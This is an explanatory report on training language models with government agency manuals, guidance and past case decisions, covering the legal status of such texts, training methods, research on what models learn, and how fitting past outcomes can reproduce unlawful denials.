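# Training Language Models on Agency Manuals, Guidance and Past Case Decisions

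## What agencies write down and how it relates to the law

Government agencies decide far more individual cases than courts do. Benefits officials grant or refuse disability pensions, for example, and immigration officials approve or refuse visas. This work is called adjudication, and the officials who do it are called adjudicators. Agency headquarters writes instructions for staff, such as manuals, standard operating procedures and policy memos, and adjudicators write decisions, often with reasons.

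Agency manuals and past decisions are plentiful, and much of each is public, so they are obvious training material for a large language model, a program that writes by predicting the next word from patterns in its training text. An agency might want such a model to answer staff questions, summarise a file or draft a decision. But neither manuals nor past decisions are the law. A manual can misstate a statute, and adjudicators can disregard the manual.

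### The order of legal authority

Legal systems rank their sources. In the United States, the ranking that matters to an agency runs roughly as follows.

| Source | Who makes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | The agency, the courts and the public |
| Regulation | The agency, usually after public notice and comment | The agency and the public, so long as it fits the statute |
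| Binding ruling | A court with authority over the agency, or the agency itself in a designated precedent | The agency, in later cases on the same point |
| Guidance | Agency headquarters | Often the front-line staff, but rarely the courts |
| Individual decision | An adjudicator | The parties to that case |

Guidance can govern thousands of decisions without having the force of law. *Schweiker v. Hansen*, a Supreme Court case that the Social Security Administration's *SSR 81-29c* (1981) reprints, shows that a manual may not help a claimant even when an official fails to follow it. In June 1974 a woman asked a Social Security field representative whether she qualified for mother's insurance benefits. He wrongly told her that she did not, and he ignored the agency's Claims Manual, which required him to advise her to file a written application if she was unsure. She applied after learning in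 May 1975 that she was eligible. The agency paid her for the twelve months before that application, the statutory maximum, but refused to pay for the earlier months that a 1974 application would have covered. The Court sided with the agency because the regulation requiring a written application was binding, while the 13-volume manual "has no legal force, and it does not bind the SSA."

Gray (2014) recounts how Moore, a disability claimant, argued that a Social Security judge had violated HALLEX, the agency's internal appeals manual. The Ninth Circuit held that HALLEX was not binding and declined to review the alleged violations. Yet Watson, in a law review comment on the same manual, points to a remark in the US Supreme Court's *Morton v. Ruiz* that agencies should follow their own internal procedures where individual rights are at stake. British courts give guidance more weight. In *Mandalia*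 (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that an applicant is entitled to a decision in line with the Home Office's published policy unless there is good reason to depart from it.

Guidance can bind firmly inside an agency. The Federal Circuit's *National Organization of Veterans' Advocates, Inc. v. Secretary of Veterans Affairs* (2020) concerned M21-1, the manual for veterans' benefits claims at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). M21-1 binds the regional office staff who make the first decision on a claim. It does not bind the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from those offices, although the Board must discuss any relevant provision. In principle, a veteran can therefore escape the manual by appealing, but few do. In 2019, VA completed more than 1.3 million disability rating claims, and the Board received 78,344 appeals. The court therefore called the manual "the last word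 for the vast majority of veterans." The National Veterans Legal Services Program (2018), writing as an advocate in a Supreme Court brief, claimed that the Board itself treats manual provisions as binding whatever their formal status.

One of the rules at issue in the Federal Circuit case shows what guidance adds to law. The regulation assigns disability ratings of 10, 20 or 30 percent for "slight", "moderate" or "severe" instability of the knee. M21-1 defined slight as up to 5 mm of movement within the joint, moderate as 5 to 10 mm, and severe as 10 to 15 mm. VA had proposed nearly the same scale as a regulation in 2017 and invited public comment, but it never adopted that regulation and put the scale in the manual instead. An adjudicator will find the manual much easier to apply than the regulation, and so would a language model, but the thresholds were set by VA headquarters and are not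 in the regulation.

The veterans' advocates argued that the second disputed rule conflicted with a court ruling. In 2016 the Federal Circuit had held that a generous rating for knee replacements was not limited to full replacements. Later that year VA added a provision to its manual telling staff to deny that rating for partial replacements claimed after July 2015. The advocates challenged the provision as unlawful. In 2020 the court decided only that it could hear the challenge, and left the merits to a smaller panel of judges.

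### Five bodies of text

The Social Security Administration's Program Operations Manual System, or POMS, is among the largest instruction manuals in American government. The agency's *Help Using The POMS* describes it as the operational reference for daily business and puts it at more than 20,000 pages, public except for some data-entry material and sensitive instructions. The table of contents in the agency's *Program Operations Manual System (POMS)* runs from retirement and disability insurance to a part headed "Notices, Letters and Paragraphs", so the manual covers the wording of letters to claimants as well as the rules for deciding their cases. POMS did not go through formal rulemaking, but the Federal Circuit noted that the Supreme Court has said the manual's definitions "nevertheless warrant respect".

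M21-1 plays the same role for veterans' claims. In Britain, the Home Office publishes instructions for asylum caseworkers on how to assess an applicant's credibility or conduct an interview, along with notes on conditions in the countries people have fled. These country notes combine evidence about those conditions, which goes out of date, with the department's view of how to treat claims in light of that evidence, and a model could easily confuse the two.

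Decided cases are the other kind of corpus. The Board of Veterans' Appeals has issued more than 3.7 million decisions since 1933, according to Audacy's *Board of Veterans Appeals 92,000 appeals by 92nd birthday*, and has recently averaged nearly 2,550 a week. VA has long published Board decisions online with personal identifiers removed, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' archived *Board of Veterans' Appeals Decisions Search* page. The federal catalogue entry for the department's *Board of Veterans' Appeals Decisions* (2017) lists a public-domain licence, so anyone may train a model on them. A Board decision does not bind the Board when it decides another veteran's case.

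U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides applications for visas, residence and citizenship, distinguishes more sharply between decisions that govern later cases and decisions that don't. Its Administrative Appeals Office reviews refusals and issues mostly "non-precedent" decisions, which, according to USCIS's *AAO Decisions* page, bind only the parties and create no policy. A decision becomes a precedent, binding on immigration officials generally, only if senior officials designate it as one. An interim memo, USCIS's *Precedent and Non-Precedent Decisions of the Administrative Appeals Office (AAO)* (2013), forbade officers to cite or rely on non-precedent decisions as guidance or legal authority in other cases, though officers could still read them. If USCIS fine-tuned a model on these decisions and used it on new applications, the old decisions would influence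 the new ones, which is close to what the memo forbade.

Lawyers search the non-precedent decisions for standards that appear in no published policy, according to the American Immigration Council's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Non-Precedent AAO Decisions* (2025), filed with two other groups. The groups filed the request because USCIS had stopped posting new decisions in March 2025 without explanation. Posting seems to have resumed, since Afsharrad (2026) collected 12,375 decisions from the agency's website for *ImmigrationReason*, some dated as late as March 2026.

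Both of these collections come from appeals, so they contain cases that somebody thought worth contesting, reviewed by more senior adjudicators than the ones who first decided them. First decisions are far more numerous, but most stay in agency files. An outsider who trains a model on published decisions therefore sees first decisions only through the appeals against them.

### Mandate, guidance and practice

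An invented case shows how far the texts can diverge. Under a statute, people with a disabling illness receive $200 a month, and anyone who applies late for good cause is also owed payment for every month missed. A court with authority over the agency has ruled that nursing a dying parent is good cause. Dana Holt applies nine months late because she was nursing her father.

Under the statute and the ruling, the agency owes Holt nine months of back payments, or $1,800. The agency's manual predates the ruling and caps back payments at three months unless the claimant was personally ill, so an adjudicator who follows it would award $600. But the office is busy, and adjudicators have awarded $0 in the last few hundred files like Holt's, usually with the sentence "The claimant has not shown good cause for the delay."

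The $1,800 answer comes from the mandate, which is what statutes, regulations and binding court rulings require of the agency. The $600 answer comes from the guidance, the agency's own written instructions and interpretations. The $0 answer comes from the practice, which is what staff actually do, as far as the record of decided cases shows. Guidance and practice can also depart from the mandate in the claimant's favour, as when an office waives a deadline that the statute makes absolute.

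A model tested on how well it matches past outcomes would score best on Holt's case by answering $0. The test would not show that this answer is $1,800 too low.

### How the text gets into a model

Engineers train a language model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of general text. They can then bring in an agency's documents in several ways.

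Continued pretraining repeats the original exercise on raw documents. Engineers might feed in all of POMS. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training reduces a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the word at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the words before it. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the manual. No one marks which passages are current, important or lawful, so an obsolete paragraph counts as much per word as a correct one.

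Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of inputs and the outputs engineers want for them. With decided cases, the input might be the facts of a claim, and the output the adjudicator's decision and written reasons. The loss has the same form but usually counts only the words of the output. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write what the adjudicator wrote. It does not account for whether the adjudicator was right unless someone has checked the decisions first.

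Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does either kind of training with fewer computing resources. A model stores its weights in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many. An agency can store this addition separately and detach it later. While attached, it changes the model's behaviour much as ordinary fine-tuning would.

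Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When an official asks a question, a program searches the agency's documents for the passages that seem most relevant and adds them to the model's input along with the question before the model answers. In Holt's case, the answer would depend heavily on whether the search found the court ruling, the manual section or a few old refusals.

Older predictive models take structured facts from an application, such as age or travel history, and return a score or a category without written reasons. They can still learn an agency's practice, because engineers often train them on past outcomes.

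### What agencies use today

Public records tend to group all of these under "AI". VA listed 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory, of which MeriTalk counted 138 as deployed, 21 in pilots, 136 in development or acquisition, and 72 already retired. Only 28 of the 367 concern benefits processing, and most of those had not been deployed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing*. The best-known working tool, Automated Decision Support, uses machine learning to gather information for a claim. VA's benefits automation office has a large language model, but an official there told GovCIO Media that it is used within a rules-based process, and the office's work is to condense claims information for human processors.

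VA also has tools that search a veteran's own claims folder, but not the manual or other veterans' decisions. These folders average about 1,300 pages, according to a contractor's case study cited by MeriTalk. U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs* reported that a VA official told Congress a trained employee decides every disability claim. However, in its October 2025 strategy, VA expects AI to become capable of "preliminary adjudication". Even so, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Building the Future* (2025) makes buying general-use tools the default where they meet the need, which suggests that VA would not turn first to a custom model trained on M21-1.

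It is harder to tell how USCIS uses AI. According to an earlier federal inventory cited by FedScoop, its Evidence Classifier uses machine learning to tag unlabelled pages in an application. An immigration attorney quoted in Financial Express' *Can AI improve your immigration approval?* says the same system compares a case "against vast historical records". These descriptions differ greatly, and the inventory is better evidence of what the tool does. For asylum claims, the agency's Pangaea Text software highlights passages that resemble other filings or look inconsistent. La Nación's *No es como antes* notes that there are no public figures for the software's error rate. *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the immigration services vendor Alma, says lawyers suspect that AI has drafted some requests for evidence, but finds no public evidence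 that it has.

The parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), has let employees use commercial chatbots for everyday drafting, according to DHS (2025). Its inventory labels some uses "high impact", which Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains in terms of a system's effect on rights or safety. The label doesn't show how a system was trained, but an entry for Immigration and Customs Enforcement is more informative. FedScoop reports that the agency's tool for processing tips runs on commercial language models not trained on agency data.

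Canada's immigration department is the clearest documented case of an agency learning from its own past decisions, and it uses an older, predictive technique. According to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the department has used machine learning since 2018 to find patterns in decisions on past applications. Staff use those patterns to help design automated systems that sort new applications by complexity. In some programmes, if-then rules also confirm the eligibility of simple, low-risk applicants before an officer makes the final decision. The department says this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications.

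*AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, states that none of the department's AI and automation tools can refuse an application or recommend refusal. The department also bars the use of generative AI to support decisions on applications, although in early 2026 it gave staff an internal chatbot for writing, summarising and analysis. The note adds that Chinook, a program that displays applicants' information to officers, does not run on AI, contrary to press reports. The Veterans Review and Appeal Board, a separate Canadian tribunal for veterans, allows its members to use AI for research and summaries, but not to generate the reasoning that determines a case.

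In these accounts, VA, USCIS and the Canadian department do not describe fine-tuning a language model on their manuals or decided cases. For USCIS in particular, this omission proves little. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS has failed to meet even the minimal disclosure standards set for it. European examples are better documented. The French government has fine-tuned its own models, and the UK Home Office has built an AI search tool for asylum staff.

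## What a model learns from manuals and guidance

Most of the evidence on what a model learns from manuals comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers trained models on medical guidelines, company policies, books and invented facts. The models often learned to repeat a document's contents but were less reliable at using them.

### From a manual page to changed weights

In Dana Holt's invented case, the manual capped back payments at three months unless the claimant was personally ill. Suppose engineers want a model to learn that rule. The simplest method is continued pretraining on the manual as it stands. A program splits each page into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for the model to predict. Where the page has "three", the model might give "three" a probability of 5 percent and "twelve" 20 percent. Training then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes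 "three" more likely. In its simplest form, the step is:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L

Here θ is the model's weights, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, a small number that limits the size of each step. One step barely changes the model, and a manual may state a rule only once.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried this method on 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. Training a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on the raw text made it worse at answering questions about the books. They suspected that the narrow material had damaged the model's general English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms for the model to learn it.

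Engineers can instead rewrite the manual as questions and answers. For example, the question might be how many months of back payment a late claimant can receive if she was nursing a relative, and the answer "three". This gives the model practice on the kinds of questions staff will ask, but whoever writes the pairs decides which parts of the manual matter enough to include.

A second language model can also write new documents that restate the rule, such as an encyclopedia article or a comparison with a neighbouring rule. Yang and colleagues' program listed the people, places and concepts in each book, then wrote passages on how pairs and triples of them were related. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Training on them raised the model's accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions from 39.49 to 56.22 percent. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the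 synthetic text, while plain paraphrases helped much less.

Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model in which training is pure memorisation. If a book links A to B and B to C, the trained model knows those two links, but it does not know that A is linked to C until some document states it. After t synthetic documents, accuracy is approximately:

p + C(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links the source states outright, and C is the further share that a reader could deduce from it. μ(k) is the share of deducible links in group k, and aₖ is the chance that one new document states a given link from that group. As t grows, the sum shrinks to zero and accuracy levels off at p + C. Rewriting can therefore make explicit what an agency manual implies, but it cannot supply a court ruling that the manual omits.

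Later work has mostly looked for better ways to vary the synthetic text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), question-and-answer pairs covered the most material, yet models learned more from documents that differed more from one another. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) attributes diminishing returns to rewrites that kept covering similar topics. Asking for documents that would help answer a specific question produced steadier gains, even when the synthetic text was more than 100 times as long as the original.

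*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of training on an agency manual. It used 178 official clinical guidelines that managers in Brazil's public health system must follow. Four language models expanded 5.4 million tokens of guidelines into about 70 million tokens of paraphrases, articles and question-and-answer pairs. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, on the result. They tested it on guidelines for which it had seen paraphrases and articles but no question-and-answer pairs.

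Continued pretraining raised accuracy on open questions from 27.9 to 86.3 percent, but on true-or-false statements, where guessing would score 50 percent, only from 59.4 to 71.1 percent. Each false statement changed one detail, such as a dose or a monitoring interval, so the model could often give the right rule when asked and still miss an error in a statement of it. Continued pretraining also made the model more likely to call statements true. It did so for 58.9 percent of them, up from 49.9 percent, although exactly half were true. Further training that rewarded correct verdicts raised the true-or-false score to 83.9 percent and removed most of this bias.

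The training lowered the model's score on a general test of following instructions from 79.7 to 69.3 percent. LoRA, a training method that needs less compute, did worse in this experiment on both the open questions (77.1 percent) and following instructions (65.6 percent).

### Reciting a rule and applying it

Training on the manual page rewards a model for reciting the rule in Holt's case, "three months, unless the claimant was personally ill", but not for applying it. To apply the rule, the model must notice that Holt's father was the one who was ill, and award $600.

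Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, separate the two skills by writing a loss for each:

L_recite = −log p(s | c)

L_apply = −log p(y | c, x)

Here s is the text of an instruction, c is a name or description that points to it, x is the facts of a case, and y is the correct result. Reducing the first loss need not reduce the second. Cook and colleagues tested this with short, invented arithmetic programs. Training a model on the text of the programs alone taught it little or nothing about running them. They had more success when they first trained Qwen3-14B on 100 other programs together with worked examples. After further training on the text of the test programs, it ran them correctly 37 percent of the time, which was still less reliable than when the program was in the prompt. Models also learned programs better from code than from English descriptions, and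 agencies write their manuals in English.

Rules with several layers of conditions are harder still. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial policies with if-else rules one, two or three levels deep. With 30,000 worked examples, Qwen2.5-32B completed 98 percent of tasks at one level and 52 percent at three. The three-level score rose to 85 percent when they added training text tailored to each type of rule, including simulated cases for the complicated conditions.

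Liu and colleagues also found that a model can apply a policy without being able to explain it. As they increased the number of worked examples for Qwen3-32B from 1,000 to 30,000, its success at three-level tasks rose from 16 to 47 percent, but its score on questions about the policy fell from 59 to 13 out of 100. They suspect that the examples taught the model solutions to particular tasks. An agency that tested only outcomes would miss this decline, and the model might then reach a correct result but explain the rule behind it incorrectly to staff.

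A model can also misapply a policy that is in its prompt. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a company's full contract policy and asked it to find clauses that broke the policy. It scored about 42 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms, compared with 74 when a separate program applied the policy as explicit logical rules. The models in all these experiments are older or much smaller than the best current ones, so the scores will date quickly.

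### Facts learned in one direction

A model can learn a fact stated in one order and still fail to retrieve it when the question reverses that order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model was right 96.7 percent of the time when given the description and asked for the name, as in training, but only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name and asked for the description.

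Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern with instructions. Models trained on "Answer [question] with [answer]" later answered more than 80 percent of test questions correctly. Those trained on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]" answered less than 7 percent correctly. Manuals often use the second order, as in "Deny the claim if the applicant has left the country", but an adjudicator starts with the fact that the applicant has left.

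The problem persists in models newer than GPT-3. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that ordinary next-word training still scored near zero on reversed questions. Hiding parts of each statement and training the model to restore them raised accuracy to 45 percent on the fictitious celebrities, but accuracy fell back to zero if the model never had to predict the name that the reversed question asked for. The model appeared to store the two directions separately rather than as a single fact. An agency would therefore do well to write each rule in both directions in its training text. More broadly, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that adding inferences from the documents to the training data helped models generalise.

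### New facts and fabrication

Teaching a model unfamiliar facts can make it less accurate about facts it already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reported the first controlled evidence of this, using one model. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models quickly lost accuracy on old facts but learned new ones slowly, and that mixing in old material only partly helped. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites similar results for long answers and for individual claims within answers.

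In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. They then tested it on other questions it could answer before training. Accuracy on these reached 93 percent while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on facts it already knew, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

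The damage depended on how closely the new facts resembled the old ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about places with random codes for names did almost no harm, even when there were a million of them. If the same is true of rules, agency manuals are risky to train on, because the rules for one benefit often closely resemble the rules for another.

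Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss to about two points with self-distillation. They kept a copy of the model from early in training and penalised the model for drifting away from the copy's predictions:

L = L_task + λL_distill

The first term rewards learning the new answers, and the second grows as the model's predictions move away from the copy's. The number λ sets the balance between them. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before. However, this work measures wrong answers to questions the model once got right, not how often a model would invent a manual section.

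### Exceptions, sources and discretion

Manuals spread a single rule over many pages. One POMS provision, which the Second Circuit's *Clark v. Astrue* (2010) quotes, stopped payments to people with certain arrest warrants "unless good cause is found", and a separate section defined good cause. One form of good cause required that the offence and the later violation were non-violent and unrelated to drugs, and that the person had committed no felony since. It also required either that the police were unwilling to act on the warrant, or that the person had only that warrant, which was at least ten years old, and met a further condition such as living in long-term care. A model could miss the exception because it failed to connect the two sections or because it could not work through so many nested conditions.

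Engineers can also lose exceptions before training begins. Abonizio and colleagues cut off each guideline after 120,000 characters to fit the models writing the synthetic text, which removed about 38 percent of the corpus. They kept the opening sections, where the main criteria usually were. In another test, they had Qwen2.5-14B write its own training text. Its documents were less than half as long as the other models', and the trained model scored 50.1 percent on open questions, against 64 percent or more when any of the other models wrote the text. They attribute the lower score to missing doses, intervals and criteria, although the shorter documents also gave the model less text to train on.

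A model can also easily lose the source of a rule. Ordinary training adjusts the same weights whether a sentence comes from a statute, a regulation or a manual, and it doesn't label what is learned with its source. A model might tell Holt that "the limit is three months" without indicating that the limit appears only in a manual, which a court could disregard. Engineers can put citations in the training text. Liu and colleagues gave each policy an identifier and used it to prompt recall, but in practice another program would have to supply the right identifier. The experiments on reversal suggest that models may be bad at the reverse task of recalling the identifier from the rule. A model also generates citations as it generates any other text, so a plausible section number is weak evidence that the section supports the answer.

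Training can also turn flexible guidance into a fixed rule. Agencies sometimes do this themselves, as VA did with M21-1's millimetre scale for knee instability, which it withdrew in January 2021, according to the Federal Circuit's *Nat'l Org. of Veterans' Advocates, Inc. v. Sec'y of Veterans Affairs*. Suppose instead that a manual leaves some flexibility by stating that staff "will normally refuse" late applications. If an engineer turns this into a question-and-answer pair, the obvious answer is "refuse". The manual does not list the unusual cases, so the training data contains many refusals and no acceptances. The experiments above did not measure how often models retain words such as "may" and "normally" after training, so the size of this effect is unknown.

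In Britain and other common-law countries, applying guidance too rigidly can make a decision unlawful. Under the rule against fettering discretion, an official to whom the law gives a choice may follow a policy but must still consider the individual case. In Britain, under *Mandalia*, an official also needs a good reason to depart from a published policy.

Suppose an applicant missed the deadline because she was in hospital. If the official refuses her because the model returned "refuse", nobody has considered her explanation. The refusal is open to challenge, even if the official could lawfully have refused her after considering it. Adding "normally" to the model's answer would not solve the problem unless the official also weighed what she said.

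### A manual provision that a court rejected

The warrant provision in POMS was unlawful even with its exceptions intact. Under the Social Security Act, a person loses benefits for a period in which the person "is violating a condition of probation or parole". Under POMS, retirement and disability payments stopped for any month in which a person had, for more than 30 continuous days, an unsatisfied warrant alleging such a violation. For Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with low incomes, a regulation at least required that the warrant rest on "an appropriate finding" of a violation. The agency had no matching regulation for retirement and disability benefits.

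Social Security staff matched police data on warrants against the agency's payment records and sent notices to the people they found. A recipient could keep the benefits by showing good cause, for instance with a court document showing that the warrant was a mistake. Anyone who failed to show good cause went without payments throughout the appeal. Five recipients sued, and three turned out not to have violated their conditions.

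A district court sided with the agency in 2008, partly out of deference to the agency's interpretation. In March 2010 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, disagreed. It held that treating a warrant as "sufficient and irrebuttable evidence" of a violation contradicted the plain meaning of the Act. In 2005 the court had rejected a similar POMS practice of treating a felony arrest warrant as proof that someone was "fleeing". These rulings rested on the wording of the statute rather than on the rule against fettering, but an irrebuttable presumption does much the same harm as fettering, since it leaves a person no way to show that the allegation is false.

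The agency first stopped the practice in the three states and ended it nationwide only on May 9, 2011, according to the Social Security Administration's *Clark v. Astrue* (2013), an instruction to its appeals staff. POMS now describes the court order in the Social Security Administration's *Clark Court Order* (2024).

In an invented case, Ray Coles receives a disability pension, and a warrant alleging that he missed a parole meeting has been open for more than 30 days. He has a signed attendance sheet showing that he was there, but the court has not yet withdrawn the warrant, and he meets none of the manual's conditions for good cause. A model trained only on the earlier manual would answer, "Payment must stop. The warrant has been unsatisfied for more than 30 days and good cause has not been shown." Under the Second Circuit's ruling, however, the agency cannot stop his payments because of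 the warrant alone.

A model that had learned the manual perfectly would give this answer, and the answer would be correct on a test written from the manual. More synthetic documents would not help, because nobody could deduce the statutory test from the warrant provision. The model's original training data might have included the Act or the court's opinion, which makes the model's actual answer harder to predict. But the new training would repeat the warrant rule in many forms, and nothing in the old manual would contradict it.

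### When documents describe conduct

Manuals describe how officials behave, and training on such descriptions can affect how a model behaves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German.

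In more recent experiments described in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Tice and colleagues showed that pretraining on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems shifted a model's own behaviour, even after further training. Li and colleagues used descriptions of desired behaviour to influence what a model learned from later fine-tuning. *Behavioral Couplings* also reports that when documents had associated several behaviours with one character, fine-tuning a model on one of those behaviours could unintentionally bring out another.

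A model trained on a manual describing officials who stop payments because of a warrant might therefore draft suspension notices for people like Coles if an agency later deploys it in that role, even if nobody had trained it on such notices. But none of these experiments used an agency manual, and speaking German is a much simpler habit than following a benefits procedure. Cook and colleagues' results suggest that a model would learn a complicated procedure less reliably from a description alone.

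## What a model learns from past decisions

Unlike a manual, which sets out what staff should do, a decided case records what one adjudicator did with one file. A model trained on thousands of these cases learns to predict what adjudicators do. Whether it also learns the law depends on how closely the adjudicators followed the law and how much of the information they saw is in the training data.

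### The training objective

Suppose engineers gather N past cases, where xᵢ is the file in case i and yᵢ is the outcome the adjudicator recorded. Fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as before, now averaged over the cases:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded outcome, given the file. In practice y is often a full written decision, but the logic is easier to follow if y is a single word, "grant" or "deny".

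Take a group of files that the model cannot tell apart, and let q be the share that adjudicators denied. If the model gives "deny" a probability of p, its average loss on the group is:

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is (p − q) / [p(1 − p)]. It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest at p = q. By this measure, the ideal model assigns "deny" a probability equal to the rate at which past adjudicators denied.

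Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* that minimising the training loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those in the data. They see this as an advantage of fine-tuning, because the model's output comes to reflect the "empirical frequencies" of the business it is meant to serve.

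The formula contains no term for the law. Suppose adjudicators denied 60 percent of the files in a group, although a court ruling required the agency to grant them all. A model that copied the adjudicators, with p = 0.6, would have a loss of 0.67 (using natural logarithms). A model that nearly always followed the ruling, with p = 0.01, would have a loss of 2.77, and further training would push it back towards 0.6.

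If adjudicators applied the law correctly and the files contain every relevant fact, the frequency of each outcome on given facts will be close to 0 or 1, and a model that matches these frequencies will usually give the lawful answer. A real model matches them only approximately, because it has limited data and may retain some information about the statute from its original training. But each additional example moves its answers closer to past decisions, whether or not those decisions were lawful.

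### How a tendency becomes a rule

If adjudicators denied 60 of 100 files that look alike, a well-trained model gives "deny" a probability of 0.6 for each file. The outcomes for the next 100 claimants then depend on how the software turns that probability into an answer.

One method, sampling, draws an answer at random according to the model's probabilities and would deny about 60 of the 100. Another, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely answer. It would deny all 100, because "deny" is more likely than "grant" on every file.

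Many systems use a setting between the two, called the temperature. A temperature of β raises each probability to the power 1/β and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Lower temperatures therefore favour the likelier answer more strongly. The table shows the effect on the 100 files and how many answers would match the recorded outcomes on average.

| Method | Denials out of 100 | Matches with the record |
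|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | about 60 | about 52 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | about 69 | about 54 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.2 | about 88 | about 58 |
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 60 |

Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the overall denial rate but often denies the wrong people, so it matches the record in only about 52 of the 100 cases. Greedy decoding denies everyone, so it matches all 60 denials but misses all 40 grants. Held-out accuracy is how often a model matches recorded outcomes in cases kept out of its training set. Engineers who chose the method with the highest held-out accuracy would therefore choose greedy decoding.

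Sampling also has a problem, because the same claimant could win one day and lose the next. An agency could instead show the official the probability. "Adjudicators denied 60 percent of files like this one" is at least an accurate description of what the model has learned, and it gives the official a reason to look for what distinguished the denied files from the rest.

### Facts missing from the file

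Often the successful and unsuccessful claims did differ. Suppose the 40 successful claimants each brought a doctor's letter to the hearing, and the agency never scanned the letters into its files. All 100 decisions could then be correct, even though the files look identical to the model. With greedy decoding, the model would deny the next 40 people who have such a letter, and nobody reading the training data could see why that was wrong.

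Gartner (2025), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, ran into this problem while building a dataset of appeals against American health insurers from public databases in New York and California. The task was to predict whether an independent reviewer would overturn the insurer's refusal to pay. The reviewers had charts, notes and diagnoses, and could ask for more. The model had only a short description of the dispute, which might be little more than "My hospital stay was denied".

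Some of these questions have no correct answer. A reviewer might overturn a refusal under the rules of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, and uphold it under New York's Medicaid programme for people with low incomes. If the description omits the patient's insurance, the model can only guess. Other descriptions are informative even when short. Under state-regulated commercial plans in California, for example, reviewers overturned more than 80 percent of appealed refusals to cover Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug.

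Gartner therefore gave the model a third possible answer, "insufficient description", alongside "upheld" and "overturned". An agency could do the same, but someone has to label the examples. Past adjudicators had the whole file, so they will rarely have written that it contained too little information for a computer to decide the case.

### Outcomes that leak into the input

Outside researchers usually have only the written decision, not the original file. They train a model to predict the result from the facts stated in the decision. But the adjudicator wrote that account of the facts after deciding the case, so it can reveal the result, a problem researchers call leakage.

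In the simplest leaks, the text states the outcome. Afsharrad points out that modern decisions from the USCIS appeals office do this in the opening paragraph, so a model can score well by copying the answer unless engineers remove that paragraph. Gartner's insurance appeals were harder to clean. The reviewer's rationale usually revealed the outcome and the background usually did not, but the summaries followed no consistent format, so a program could not separate the two by cutting the text at a keyword. Gartner marked by hand the passages containing information a patient could have known before appealing, then used them to train a program to extract similar passages from the remaining summaries.

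The style of a decision can also leak its outcome. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, gives an example from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. When the court rejects an appeal, it typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que". When it overturns the lower court, it uses "alors que". Two earlier studies reported accuracies of 97 and 98.6 percent on about 126,000 of the court's decisions, and Zambrano suspects that their models had mostly learned to recognise such stock phrases.

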